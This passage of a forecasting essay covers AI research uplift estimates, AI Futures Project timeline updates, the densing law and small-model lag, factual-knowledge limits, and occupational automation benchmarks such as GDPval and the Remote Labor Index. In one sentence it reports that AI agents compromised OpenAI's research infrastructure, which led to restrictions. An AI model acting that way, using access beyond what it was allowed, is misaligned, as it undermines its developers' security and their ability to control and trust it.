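But 3.1 agent-days aren't equivalent to 3.1 extra researchers, because an hour an agent spends on an approach that fails counts the same as an hour it spends fixing the bug. The number of experiments is also a poor measure. A researcher who had time for only ten a month, and chose the most promising, might run thirty with agents, but the extra twenty would be ones she had previously thought not worth running. OpenAI's computing power also grew over the period, so there would have been more experiments even without agents.

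Research activity can diverge widely from progress, as it did at OpenAI in August. The company ran a record number of experiments that month despite new limits on its research. In late July, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, it imposed restrictions that sharply reduced reinforcement learning. Further security rules then cut the computing power for reinforcement learning on its most advanced models by 59% in a week. Researchers moved to less advanced models, which absorbed about 85% of the lost computing power.

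Code output has the same problem. Kwa has tried to estimate researcher uplift from Anthropic's figures for code output, using assumptions that some of his colleagues at METR reject. If researchers used to spend half their time on other work, and each piece of code still requires the same amount of that work, they could only double their code output even if writing code took no time. A bigger rise means either that AI has sped up the other work too or that people now write code they wouldn't have bothered with before. One commenter on Kwa's post described the second possibility, in which a team can test more product ideas at lower cost but finds good ones about as often as before.

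OpenAI accepts the general point and expects the tasks hardest to automate to take up more of its researchers' effort. High-level planning was still a minimal share of what its agents wrote. In November, OpenAI added measures of where researchers spend their time, how agent use compares with labour costs, and how capability is growing on its own version of the ECI. The last is closest to METR's measure of pace because it tracks improvements in models rather than how busy researchers are, but it can't separate the contribution of agents from that of extra chips.

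### From uplift to a date

The AI Futures Project had begun to use uplift in its forecasts before METR's assessment. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) preferred uplift to the time horizon because they had a clearer idea of how much uplift an Automated Coder (AC) would provide than of what its time horizon would be.

Their simple version has three parameters. An uplift of 1x means that AI makes no difference, so the gain from AI is the uplift minus 1. If this gain doubles every $D$ months, the wait until AC is

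$$D\,\log_2\!\left(\frac{u_{\text{AC}}-1}{u_0-1}\right),$$

where $u_0$ is today's coding uplift and $u_{\text{AC}}$ the uplift at AC. Kokotajlo's median estimates in August were 2x today, 20x at AC and a doubling time of 5 months. The gain therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which is 4.25 doublings and takes about 21 months. That puts AC in May 2028.

| Coding uplift in August 2026 | AC if the gain doubles every 3.5 months | AC if it doubles every 5 months |
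|---|---|---|
| 1.04x (METR's February estimate for new recruits) | March 2029 | April 2030 |
| 1.2x (METR's February estimate for returning developers) | July 2028 | May 2029 |
| 2x (Kokotajlo) | November 2027 | May 2028 |
| 4x (Anthropic's staff survey) | May 2027 | September 2027 |

The top two rows are pessimistic because they use an underestimate from February as the true value for August. Even so, the whole table spans only three years. Using 32x for AC, the median output of the group's full model, adds less than four months to Kokotajlo's date.

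The doubling time is harder to defend than the other two numbers. The speed-up reported in Anthropic's staff surveys rose from 1.25x to 4x in seven months, so the gain above 1x grew twelvefold, doubling every two months. The group lengthened the doubling time to 3.5 months because Mythos was ahead of Anthropic's long-run trend. Kokotajlo raised it to 5 months, partly in deference to researchers who thought growth was slower. Lifland and colleagues argue that staff may well exaggerate, but that this distorts the doubling time only if the exaggeration has been growing. That is right if people overstate the gain by a constant factor. But in METR's 2025 trial, people reported a gain when there was a loss, which overstatement by a constant factor can't explain.

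### How the dates moved

| Published | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | AC | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | AC | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | AC | Slightly earlier | Slightly earlier |
| November 2026 | SAR | 2027 | 2027 |

The last row is a bigger change than it looks, because a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) is a harder milestone than AC.

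Some press reports mistook the December forecasts for a long delay and said AGI had moved from 2027 to 2034, though neither date was the authors' median. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) had added a note to *AI 2027* in November 2025 to prevent this kind of misunderstanding. *Introducing AI 2027*, a co-author's launch post on Astral Codex Ten, had put some team members' medians as late as the early 2030s and advised readers to think of the scenario as faster than about 80% of the possibilities. Kokotajlo's median for AGI moved back by about two years, from 2028 to about 2030.

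The April update reversed most of that delay. The AI Futures Project had switched to METR's revised task suite and added newer models, and Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the horizon's current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. He also lowered his estimate of the 80% time horizon required for AC from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. That cut removes 1.6 doublings, or about six months, so roughly a third of his change came from a new judgement about what AC requires rather than from measured progress towards it.

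By August the group had three ways to forecast when AC would arrive, based on time horizons, coding uplift and revenue. Kokotajlo was struck that they gave nearly the same answer, but the agreement is less striking given that one person chose the inputs to all three. The authors tried not to look at the results while choosing the inputs, but acknowledge that they may have leaned towards their existing views.

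In August, before METR's report, the most aggressive of the group's model distributions, Kokotajlo's, gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up overall progress by 1.7x or more in November. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) had put real progress at 65% of the AI 2027 scenario's pace, later revised to 75%. METR's estimate instead put AI's contribution to research five months ahead of the scenario.

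In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (10 November 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all now expect SAR in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development by much. Their estimates of the chance of Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) before 2028 range from 35% to 65%.

They made these forecasts in several ways. If research taste keeps improving at its recent rate, SAR arrives in July or September 2027, depending on how they treat uncertainty in the inputs. Extending Anthropic's chart of how much of its research AI has automated gives late 2027, and self-reported labour uplift gives mid-2028. None of these methods accounts for further speed-ups from AI, so they regard the forecasts as conservative in that respect, though relying on self-reports could make the forecast too early.

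They also reran the full model and kept only the simulations in which AI's contribution matched METR's estimate. The median date for SAR in those simulations is February 2027, about three months after the forecast was published. Also requiring AI's contribution to have been 1.2x in May makes the date later, because it implies slower growth than in most of the simulations they kept.

This filtering treats METR's figure as certain. But a forecaster who in August thought 1.7x very unlikely should also suspect that November's measurement of 1.7x is noisy, and settle on an estimate between the earlier forecast and the measurement. The surviving simulations are also ones that the model's builders had considered improbable three months earlier, so there is little reason to trust their predictions about 2027. Lifland and colleagues looked for the error that had made the model too slow but reached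 no firm conclusion.

### Doubts about the doubling

METR's range also allows for a much smaller speed-up. If the true pace is 1.3x and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI is making progress about 1.24x as fast. That would fall within the 1.15x to 1.3x that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected this year, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, and the August forecasts would need little correction.

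The claim that progress has doubled depends on the assumption that a point gained at the top of the index represents as much improvement as a point gained lower down. If the harder questions are easier than the index implies, scores will rise faster even if the underlying rate of progress stays the same. This is one reason METR's result varies from 1.1x to 2.9x depending on the analysis.

Sceptics can also accept that progress has accelerated but dispute the cause. In April, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of capability and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. People invented that method, and a new method can raise the trend without any feedback loop. Mythos may be a similar case, since it appears to belong to a new, larger class of Anthropic model.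 Mowshowitz concedes that someone looking only at public models could argue that Mythos was a single jump and that the rate of progress was otherwise unchanged. He thinks the scores of unreleased models rule this out, because they continue the steeper trend.

Revenue, which the AI Futures Project also extrapolates, can mislead in another way. Todd (2026) finds in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of the frontier companies he tracked grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in 2026. But OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold, so combined growth speeds up as Anthropic's share of the total rises, even if neither company's growth rate changes.

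The restriction to well-specified tasks is probably the most important limit. The index consists mostly of tests with clear goals and checkable answers, while a SAR also has to decide what is worth testing. METR reported no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration over the next year. Its staff saw the evidence, so their judgment deserves some weight, but it covers only one company and one year.

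Some people who had expected fast progress think the reaction has gone too far. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of SAR in 2027 not far below 50% and complains that others are treating superintelligence that year as the baseline. If nobody slows down, he would be surprised to see nothing close to SAR by the end of 2028. OpenAI's target for an automated AI researcher is March 2028.

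## How soon small models match frontier models

The building firm's owner, who wants to keep payroll data in the office, has to wait for a small model to match frontier models. On common benchmarks, that wait was 6 to 12 months in August 2025. The wait may grow longer for some parts of the job, because small models have been catching up much faster in reasoning than in knowledge.

### How capability gets into a small model

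Better training data has probably contributed the most to small models' gains. Meta trained the first Llama model, released in February 2023, on 1.4 trillion tokens (a token is a word or part of one). It trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion carefully cleaned tokens. In *Densing Law of LLMs*, Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024) attribute most of the rise in capability per parameter over that period to larger and better datasets.

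Distillation means training a small model on a large one's outputs. These can be worked solutions to thousands of problems or the large model's probability for every possible next word. A small model learns more from either than from the same amount of raw web text. DistilBERT, an early example that Epoch AI cites, kept 97% of the original model's capability with 40% fewer parameters and 3% of the training compute.

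Small models also gain from reasoning at length before they answer. In scores that Epoch AI collected, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B got 47% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, in September 2024. DeepSeek then trained a model of the same family and size on the written reasoning of its much larger R1, a method called distillation. The new model scored 62% in January 2025. Distillation and longer reasoning both contributed to that gain, but the scores don't show how much each added. Writing thousands of words before each answer also takes more inference compute and memory.

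Low-precision storage doesn't make a model more capable, but it lets a bigger one fit on the same card. Developers commonly train with 16 bits per parameter, and users can then round each parameter to about 4 bits. Epoch AI works out the largest model that fits on NVIDIA's RTX 5090, a gaming card that cost under $2,500, from

$$\text{memory} = 0.54\ \text{bytes} \times \text{parameters} + \text{cache} + \text{overhead}.$$

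The card has 29.8 gibibytes of memory. At about 8,000 tokens, the cache, which stores intermediate results for the text the model has read and written, uses 6.6 gibibytes, and overhead uses another 2. The rest can hold about 40 billion parameters at 4 bits each, but only 11 billion at 16 bits. Rounding parameters to well below 4 bits usually reduces quality too much.

An agent on a long task needs a bigger cache than a model answering a short question, so the card has room only for a smaller model. At 20,000 tokens, which some reasoning models average in a single answer, the cache takes about 15 gibibytes and the limit on model size falls to roughly 25 billion parameters. Techniques for shrinking the cache can recover some of that space.

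Mixture-of-experts models make it unclear what counts as small. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-A22B has 235 billion parameters but activates only 22 billion of them for each token. It does about as much arithmetic as a small model, but when quantized to 4 bits it still needs around 127 gigabytes of memory, because any of its experts may be needed for the next token. Epoch AI counts all the parameters, since they all have to fit on the graphics card. By that count, these models look slightly weak for their size, because they tend to do worse than an ordinary model with the same total number of parameters, though better than one with the same number of active parameters.

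### The densing law

Xiao and colleagues tried to measure how quickly all the improvements in training add up. They define a model's capability density as

$$\rho = \frac{\hat N(S)}{N},$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters the model has, $S$ is its benchmark score, and $\hat N(S)$ is the number that a reference model would need to get the same score. A 4-billion-parameter model that does as well as a 12-billion-parameter reference model has a density of 3.

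The hard part is $\hat N$, because nobody has trained the reference model at every size. The team trained six small versions, from 5 million to 800 million parameters, and measured their loss, which is how badly a model predicts the correct answers to the benchmark questions. They fitted the curve

$$L = aN^{-\alpha} + bD^{-\beta},$$

where $D$ is the number of training tokens. Models this small mostly guess on the benchmarks themselves, so the team used larger, well-trained models to fit a second, S-shaped curve that relates loss to score. To get a model's effective size, they work backwards from its score to a loss, and from that loss to $N$, with $D$ fixed at 1 trillion tokens.

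They applied the method to 29 open-weight models and five benchmarks of general knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding. The highest density at each date grew exponentially, so that

$$\ln \rho_{\max} = At + B.$$

With $t$ in days, $A$ was about 0.007, which means that density doubled every 3.3 months. The team later published a version in *Nature Machine Intelligence* with 51 models up to April 2025. Tsinghua University's *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law"* reports a doubling time of 3.5 months for that version.

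Suppose some level of performance takes 1 trillion parameters today. Matching it with 8 billion would require a 125-fold reduction, or about 7 doublings of density, which would take about 24 months. Matching it with 40 billion, which fit on a gaming card, would require 4.6 doublings, or 16 months. Better chips hardly change these estimates, because computing power at a given price doubles only every 2.1 years. Including it shortens the doubling time from a little over three months to 88 days.

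If the trend continued for another 24 months, a model with 64 million parameters, about the size of DistilBERT, would match the trillion-parameter performance. That is hard to believe, so the trend presumably slows at some point, but the fitted line can't be used to predict that point.

The estimate also has weaknesses at today's model sizes. It extrapolates from reference models with under a billion parameters. Some developers train on material resembling the test questions, which Xiao and colleagues acknowledge distorts the measured density. The researchers tested models only before the final training that turns them into assistants, so the result leaves out most of the gains from longer reasoning.

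Xiao and colleagues also compared several distilled or pruned models (pruning removes the less useful parts of a network) with the larger models they came from. Only Gemma-2-9B had more capability per parameter than its original. They suspect that developers don't train the compressed versions for long enough. Learning from a large teacher may well make a small model better than it would otherwise have been, but the small model can still have less capability per parameter than the teacher.

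### Six to twelve months on one card

Epoch AI directly measured how long small models take to match frontier models. It compared the best open-weight models that would fit on the leading gaming graphics card of the time with the best models of any kind. On each measure, it drew a trend line through the top scores of each group and took the average distance between the two lines.

| Measure | What it tests | Average lag |
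|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | A composite that includes the next two tests | 6.3 months |
| MMLU-Pro | Knowledge and reasoning across academic subjects | 7.3 months |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 7.4 months |
| LM Arena | People's votes between two models' answers | 12.4 months |

Individual scores are consistent with the averages. EXAONE 4.0, a 32-billion-parameter model from LG, scored 74% on GPQA Diamond in July 2025, seven months after OpenAI's o1 scored 75%.

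The lag is longest where people judge the answers. This fits Epoch AI's warning that developers are more likely to tune small models to particular benchmarks, which would make the lag in real use longer than the shorter estimates suggest. But small models were gaining 125 LM Arena points a year and the frontier only 80, rates that would have closed the gap of roughly 80 points in under two years. Small models can't overtake the frontier, because it includes the best model of any size, so either their gains slow or the frontier models become small too.

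The scores end in August 2025, but the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks, allows a rough update. In Epoch AI's data from May 2026, Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Flash, a 35-billion-parameter model released in February 2026, scores 144.9. That is between Claude 3.7 Sonnet (142.0), released twelve months earlier, and OpenAI's o3 (147.3), released ten months earlier, so the lag was 10 to 12 months. In April Alibaba's next Flash model scored 145.2, still below o3 a year after o3's release.

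This check relies on one family of models, and each score has a margin of error of several points. Google's Gemma 4, with 31 billion parameters, came out in April and has no ECI score in the data. Still, nothing in this check suggests that the lag has shortened since 2025. A lag of about a year also agrees better with the LM Arena result than with the three shorter ones.

### The four-month lag is about something else

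The often-quoted four-month lag for open models is also an Epoch AI estimate. It covers open-weight models of *any* size between January and May 2026, the best of which averaged 8 ECI points behind the frontier. It uses a generous test, which counts an open model as having caught up with an older frontier model once the difference between them is no longer statistically significant. If the open model's score has to be strictly higher, the lag is six months.

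One of these models, Kimi K2.5 from the Chinese company Moonshot, has 1 trillion parameters. Stored at 4 bits each, the parameters alone would fill the memory of 17 RTX 5090 graphics cards. The building firm's owner could download the model for free but would not have the hardware to run it.

The lag averaged three months from 2023 to October 2025, so open models have fallen slightly further behind. Epoch AI thinks four months may be an underestimate, because open models tend to do worse than closed ones on private benchmarks, whose questions developers can't practise on, and because the leading companies don't always release their most capable models.

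### Catch-up algorithmic progress

Another way to forecast when small models will match frontier models is to estimate how quickly training gets more efficient. Catch-up algorithmic progress is the rate of decline in the training compute needed to reach a capability that some model already has. It can be faster than progress at the frontier, because a company catching up can train on the leader's outputs and already knows that the goal is reachable.

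*The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on governments' ability to restrain AI, gives the range of estimates as 3x to 60x a year. The rate greatly affects how soon small models could match frontier models. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 120 times as much compute to train GPT-5 as to train gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model it released the same week in August 2025. The table shows when a training run with only as much compute as gpt-oss-20b's could produce a model as capable as GPT-5.

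| Yearly fall in the compute needed | Wait after August 2025 | Date |
|---|---|---|
| 3x | 4.4 years | December 2029 |
| 10x | 2.1 years | September 2027 |
| 20x | 1.6 years | March 2027 |
| 60x | 1.2 years | October 2026 |

Epoch AI considers its compute estimate for GPT-5 speculative. These dates are for a small *training run*, which isn't quite the same as a small model. A company can match a frontier model sooner by training a small model on far more text than gpt-oss-20b's developers used, though each addition of text helps less.

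*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three low estimates that all come to 3x or 4x a year, but their agreement is partly a coincidence. One concerns the compute for the initial stage of training, another concerns the price of *running* open models after allowing for cheaper hardware, and the third is a guess by Dario Amodei. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) gets about 3.5x from METR's time horizons. It calculates how much of the growth in horizons extra compute should have produced and attributes the rest to better methods. The calculation includes gains from later stages of training, but the strength of the link between compute and horizon comes from just two model families.

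The high estimates come from a simpler method, which is to pick a level of capability, find the models that reached it with less and less compute, and draw a line through them. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) tried this alongside its main method. It reports that the compute needed fell by between 2x and 400x a year, with a median of about 10x, and calls the approach quite unreliable.

A handful of models determine each line, so one unusual pair can badly distort it. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, with similar performance and roughly a fifth of the training compute. Taken literally, that is a fivefold gain in training efficiency in a month, or $5^{12}$ (about 240 million) in a year. The gap arose because xAI had used more compute than it needed, not because algorithms improved that much in a month.

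Researchers also disagree about how to count compute when a small model is distilled from a large one. They usually count only the small model's compute, even when the large model wrote its training data. If the teacher took 100 units of compute and the student took 3, the student looks 33 times as efficient, although the two together took 103. Counting only the student is reasonable for estimating how soon someone can copy an existing capability, but misleading for estimating how soon someone could have reached it without the teacher. Tuning to benchmarks also raises the estimates, since a model can match an older one's scores without being as useful.

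More sophisticated statistical methods also have problems. One of Epoch AI's estimates assumed that all companies have equally good methods at any given time, and a critic argued that this assumption might make the estimated rate up to nine times too fast. In Epoch AI's newsletter, Anson Ho gives a best guess of 10x a year, with an 80% interval of 2x to 50x, and says his answer might change from day to day.

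Many of the efficiency gains may be available only to large training runs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 88% of the gains it could account for (on a logarithmic scale) to two changes that help more in larger training runs: the move to the transformer and a better balance between a model's size and the amount of text it learns from. If that is right, part of the measured progress came from companies building larger models, and a developer with a small budget can't expect all of it. The evidence is far from conclusive, because the paper extrapolates from tiny training runs across about five orders of magnitude.

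### Facts don't compress

The most direct evidence against the densing law as a general rule comes from a test of factual knowledge. A model can calculate the product of two large numbers it has never seen multiplied, but it has to store facts such as the year a particular bridge opened. Earlier research suggests that models store only about 2 to 4 bits of factual knowledge per parameter. At that rate, a model with 8 billion parameters can hold 2 to 4 gigabytes of facts, however well it is trained.

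Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, put 1,400 such questions to a large number of models. They range from facts that almost any model knows to the founding years of obscure institutions and the specialities of little-known computer scientists. For 100 open-weight models released between September 2023 and June 2026, Li fitted

$$\text{accuracy} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 \log_{10} N + \beta_2 \times \text{months}.$$

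Here $\beta_1$ is the benefit of size and $\beta_2$ is the monthly improvement among models of the same size. Ten times as many parameters added about 15 percentage points. If factual knowledge followed the densing law, then 3.5 months of progress would be worth as much as a doubling of $N$, and the monthly gain would be

$$\beta_2 = \frac{0.149 \times \log_{10} 2}{3.5} \approx 0.013,$$

or about 15 points a year. Li found 0.0013, a tenth of that, and couldn't distinguish it from zero. Even the top of the 95% confidence interval, 0.0033, is only a quarter of the predicted rate. In other words, a new small model knows roughly as much as an old one of the same size.

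The same kind of analysis shows reasoning improving much faster than factual recall among models of a fixed size. Scores on GPQA Diamond rose by about 2 points a month, while scores on SimpleQA, another test of factual recall, rose by 0.03. Each comparison uses only 10 to 30 models, and developers reported most of the scores themselves, but these limitations can't easily explain such a large difference.

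Xiao and colleagues fitted the densing law to exams, reasoning and code, and Li accepts that it holds for skills of that kind, so Li overstates the main result by calling it a falsification of the law. Together, the two studies suggest that "as good as a frontier model" will come to mean different things for different kinds of work. Mixture-of-experts models are also consistent with this. Their total number of parameters predicts factual knowledge better than the number active at each step ($R^2$ of 0.67 against 0.41), which means that inactive parameters still add to a model's factual knowledge.

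Longer reasoning doesn't solve the problem. Li compared 30 pairs of models with and without extended reasoning and found that it raised scores by an average of 2.3 points. The gain was largest on questions of medium difficulty and disappeared on the hardest, which suggests that reasoning helps a model retrieve stored knowledge but can't fill in what is missing.

How much this matters depends on what the model can look up. The building firm's agent can read this year's tax rates from a database, and it doesn't need the opening dates of bridges. But a model needs some knowledge to work out what to look up. Like a bookkeeper, it won't search for a tax relief that it doesn't know exists.

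### Long tasks on small models

Most of the benchmarks above consist of short questions, unlike a bookkeeper's monthly work. In February 2026, Qwen 3.5 Flash scored 144.9 on the index, and the best public model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 156.6. At the index's original rate of about 5 points per doubling of the time horizon, that gap of nearly 12 points makes the small model's horizon about a fifth as long. A small model that lags by less than a year could therefore fail after an hour and a half of work when the best model can handle a full working day.

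This is only a conversion from benchmark scores, a step that also weakens Naam's comparison, and tuning to benchmarks probably makes it overstate the small model's ability. The memory limit is also tightest on long tasks, where the larger cache leaves less room for the parameters. An agent that makes slightly more mistakes per step, and is slightly worse at noticing them, can fall far behind over several hundred steps.

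Some of these problems can be fixed. An agent can write notes to a file and clear its cache, and it can hand a difficult step to a larger model. Handing off a step sends some payroll information out of the office, though a firm might accept that if the agent sends only an anonymised question.

### Could a small model be an AGI?

If the benchmark lag held for all cognitive work, a small AGI would follow the first large one by about a year. Most people who have thought about small models seem to expect a different lag, but they disagree about whether it would be longer or shorter.

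The least ambitious case for small models is that they can be useful without being general. In *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025), researchers at NVIDIA argue that most of what an agent does is narrow and repetitive, such as filling in a form or choosing which program to run. A small model trained for one such step can do it well enough and costs less to run. They propose systems in which small models do the routine steps and a large one does the rest. At the building firm, one small model might read the invoices and another match the payments, while a frontier model handles disputed bills.

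On this view, small models will take over a growing share of the steps inside agents, possibly well before AGI. Li's results are compatible with this, since a model that reads invoices doesn't need to know much else. The weak point is dividing the work, because somebody has to decide which steps are routine, and real work often turns unusual halfway through. If frontier models become cheap enough, firms may also prefer one model that can do everything to maintaining several specialised ones.

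Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, expects small models to be much more general. He imagines a "cognitive core" that can reason and use tools but lacks most encyclopedic knowledge and looks facts up when needed. In an interview with Patel in October 2025, he suggested that a core of about a billion parameters might eventually be enough. If he is right, small models will keep falling behind frontier models on tests like Li's but will almost match them on tasks where they can use a search engine.

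That fits the evidence so far rather well, since reasoning has been compressed into small models but factual knowledge hasn't. But the two may not separate as cleanly as Karpathy hopes. A good lawyer can notice an odd clause in a contract without looking up every way a contract can go wrong, because she has read hundreds of ordinary ones. It isn't obvious whether that counts as reasoning or knowledge. If much expert judgement is like this, the core will have to be considerably larger than a billion parameters.

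Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AI, thinks the trends in this section may be irrelevant. He doubts that large language models will lead to AGI and expects it to come from a different paradigm, closer to how the human brain learns. People learn from far less data than language models do, and their brains use about as much power as a light bulb. Byrnes infers that once somebody finds the right algorithm, AI built on it could go from unimpressive results to superintelligence quickly, with little further research or hardware.

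On this view, small models would not lag behind the frontier, because the first AGI would be small enough to run almost anywhere. Benchmarks would also give little warning, so the argument is hard to test: it predicts years without any sign of the new paradigm. Rapid progress in language models is evidence against the premise that they will stall, but it has no bearing on how much hardware a better algorithm would need. A forecaster can reasonably put some probability on this outcome without knowing when it would happen.

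The opposite expectation is that general capability will keep depending on scale. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme version, in which better algorithms raise capability only up to a limit set by the amount of training compute. Small training runs would then gain little, even if automated researchers found far better algorithms. Small models would still match old frontier models on old tests, but they would remain behind in breadth of knowledge and on the longest tasks. The first small AGI might arrive many years after the first large one, or not at all.

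These expectations should start to diverge soon. Li uses GPT-5.5's knowledge of obscure facts to estimate that the model, released in April 2026, has an effective size of 4.7 trillion parameters, with a 90% range of 1.5 to 15 trillion. Under the densing law, a 40-billion-parameter model that fits on a gaming card would match its performance after about 24 months, in spring 2028. With a lag of 6 to 12 months, this would happen by April 2027 at the latest. If small models reach GPT-5.5's benchmark scores by April 2027 but still can't do the same work, that would support the view that scale matters and suggest that the benchmarks are a poor measure of ability.

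The tie to scale may depend on what researchers choose to work on. Companies with enormous data centres look for methods that work well in them. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests that if compute stopped growing, or if an AI had to improve itself with a fixed amount of compute, the search might shift to methods that make better use of small training runs, which some academic laboratories already work on.

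## How much of an occupation AI agents can do

No model can yet do most jobs from start to finish, but many models can do parts of them. To estimate how large those parts are, economists usually treat an occupation as a list of tasks. O\*NET, a US government database, has such lists for hundreds of occupations. A bookkeeper's list would include entering invoices, matching payments and running the payroll.

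Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* divides AI research into more than sixty tasks and rates how far current AI automates each one, on a scale from 0 to 5. Epoch AI calls this a first attempt and asks readers to report any tasks it missed.

A task is "exposed" to AI if a model could plausibly save a lot of time on it. An AI has done the task in a test if it produced acceptable work from files someone prepared for it. The task is automated only when an employer gets it done month after month without a person doing it. Payroll at a building firm could be exposed, and an agent might pass a test on it, while the firm's bookkeeper still runs it every month.

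The best-known exposure estimates come from *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou et al., 2023). It counted a task as exposed if a language model, or software built on one, could at least halve the time the task takes without lowering quality. It estimated that about 80% of American workers had jobs in which at least a tenth of the tasks were exposed, and 19% had jobs in which at least half were. These figures are now mainly of historical interest, because people and GPT-4 rated the tasks from short descriptions before useful agents existed, and nobody checked whether a model could do the work.

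### Professional deliverables and freelance projects

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) tests AI on work that produces a document or a spreadsheet. It covers 44 occupations from the nine sectors that contribute most to US GDP. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience devised its 1,320 tasks from their own work, and the tasks take people about seven hours each. In one, an account manager at a medical equipment maker has to prepare a price quote that meets World Health Organization standards. Experts compare the AI's version with a professional's, without knowing which is which, and choose the better one or call it a tie.

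At launch in autumn 2025, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied just under half of the comparisons. Models lost mainly because they formatted the work badly or didn't follow the instructions exactly, according to One Useful Thing's *Real AI Agents and Real Work*. By February 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro had won or tied 74%, as Brand and Burnham (2026) reported in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* Ties made up 14 percentage points of that.

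The best current models probably score higher, but recent results are hard to compare with human work. The score tables in OpenAI's launch post *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026) include other tests of professional work but not GDPval. The firm Artificial Analysis runs its own version of GDPval, which compares models only with one another. *Claude Opus 5 is a workhorse* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 scored 1861 on this version, over 100 points more than Claude Fable 5. On the usual scale for such ratings, a model with a 100-point lead wins about 64% of the time, but the ratings don't measure how either model compares with a professional.

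The Remote Labor Index (RLI) tests AI agents on whole projects that freelancers had already completed for clients on Upwork (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025, *Remote Labor Index*). The average project took a person 29 hours and cost about $600, though the median was 11.5 hours and $200. One project, a 3D model of a set of earbuds with five product animations, took 60 hours. According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, three evaluators compare the AI's work with the freelancer's, and the project counts as automated if most of them think a reasonable client would accept the AI's version as at least as good.

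In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, managed this on six of the 240 projects, or 2.5%. Those six were cheaper than average. By Scale AI's count, they were worth $1,720 of the $143,991 total, or 1.2%. By mid-2026, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* put Claude Fable 5 at 15.8%, Claude Opus 4.8 at 8.3% and GPT-5.5 at 6.3%. Going from 2.5% to 15.8% in about eight months is a doubling every three months.

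Some of that rise came from better test conditions. The first agents had one hour and up to $30 of computing per project, while the later ones had 24 hours, better software, and a second agent that criticised each draft. Fable 5 also had a budget of $150. But Claude Opus 4.5 scored less than 4% even after the test's developers had extended the time limit and added software, so the models must have improved too. The sample is also small. Fable 5's score amounts to 38 projects, which is compatible with a true rate from about 11% to 21%. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released stronger models, which would probably do better.

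### Why the scores differ so much

| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the tasks | Professionals devised them for the test | Past projects from Upwork |
| Typical output | Documents, spreadsheets, emails | 3D models, video, audio, design |
| Average human time | 7 hours | 29 hours |
| Best score at launch in 2025 | Just under 50% | 2.5% |
| Best score in February 2026 | 74% | 4% |

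The mid-2026 results are evidence against attributing the low RLI scores to project length, though RLI projects are four times as long and Brand and Burnham give length as one reason. The Center for AI Safety grouped the projects by how long they took people and found that agents did about as well on long ones as on short ones, or slightly better. Agents still couldn't do some quick jobs, such as transcribing music, but they finished some digital art and coding that would take a person hours.

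The kind of output matters more. RLI uses projects that evaluators can judge by looking or listening, so it includes a lot of multimedia work, which models do much less well than text. More than half of GDPval's tasks are based on research, and most end in text or an office file, which language models handle best. An agent might therefore score well on a consultant's memo and badly on a product designer's drawings, and both scores could be accurate.

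Judges can also be too generous if they see only the surface of the work. One RLI client wanted a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 supplied an attractive picture made with an image generator, but the 3D model behind it was crude and untextured. A judge would have to open the model to discover this. RLI's instructions tell evaluators to judge as a reasonable client would, but little is known about how GDPval's experts choose.

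Neither score is the share of an occupation that agents can do. In both tests the agent gets everything it needs at the start, works once and receives no feedback. A test called APEX-Agents is closer to an office in one respect, since it hides the relevant documents among unrelated files and half-finished projects. Its banking, consulting and law tasks take people only about two hours, yet the best score in February was 30%. (Its designers had also adjusted the tasks to make them harder for models, so the mess isn't the only reason.)

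In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) object to choosing tasks by their share of GDP. They expect AI's effects to be concentrated in a few fields, so their test covers chip design, quantitative trading and similar work, and leaves out government and real estate. This is a sensible way to track the best models, but a poor way to measure how much of the economy's ordinary work agents can do.

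### The standard for an employee

To approximate a real job more closely, Epoch AI tested models on its own staff's work (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Six models each attempted 11 tasks, including designing graphics, writing short research reports and planning experiments. Each model had its own workspace and Google account and about the same context as a new employee. It got one attempt at each task, without help.

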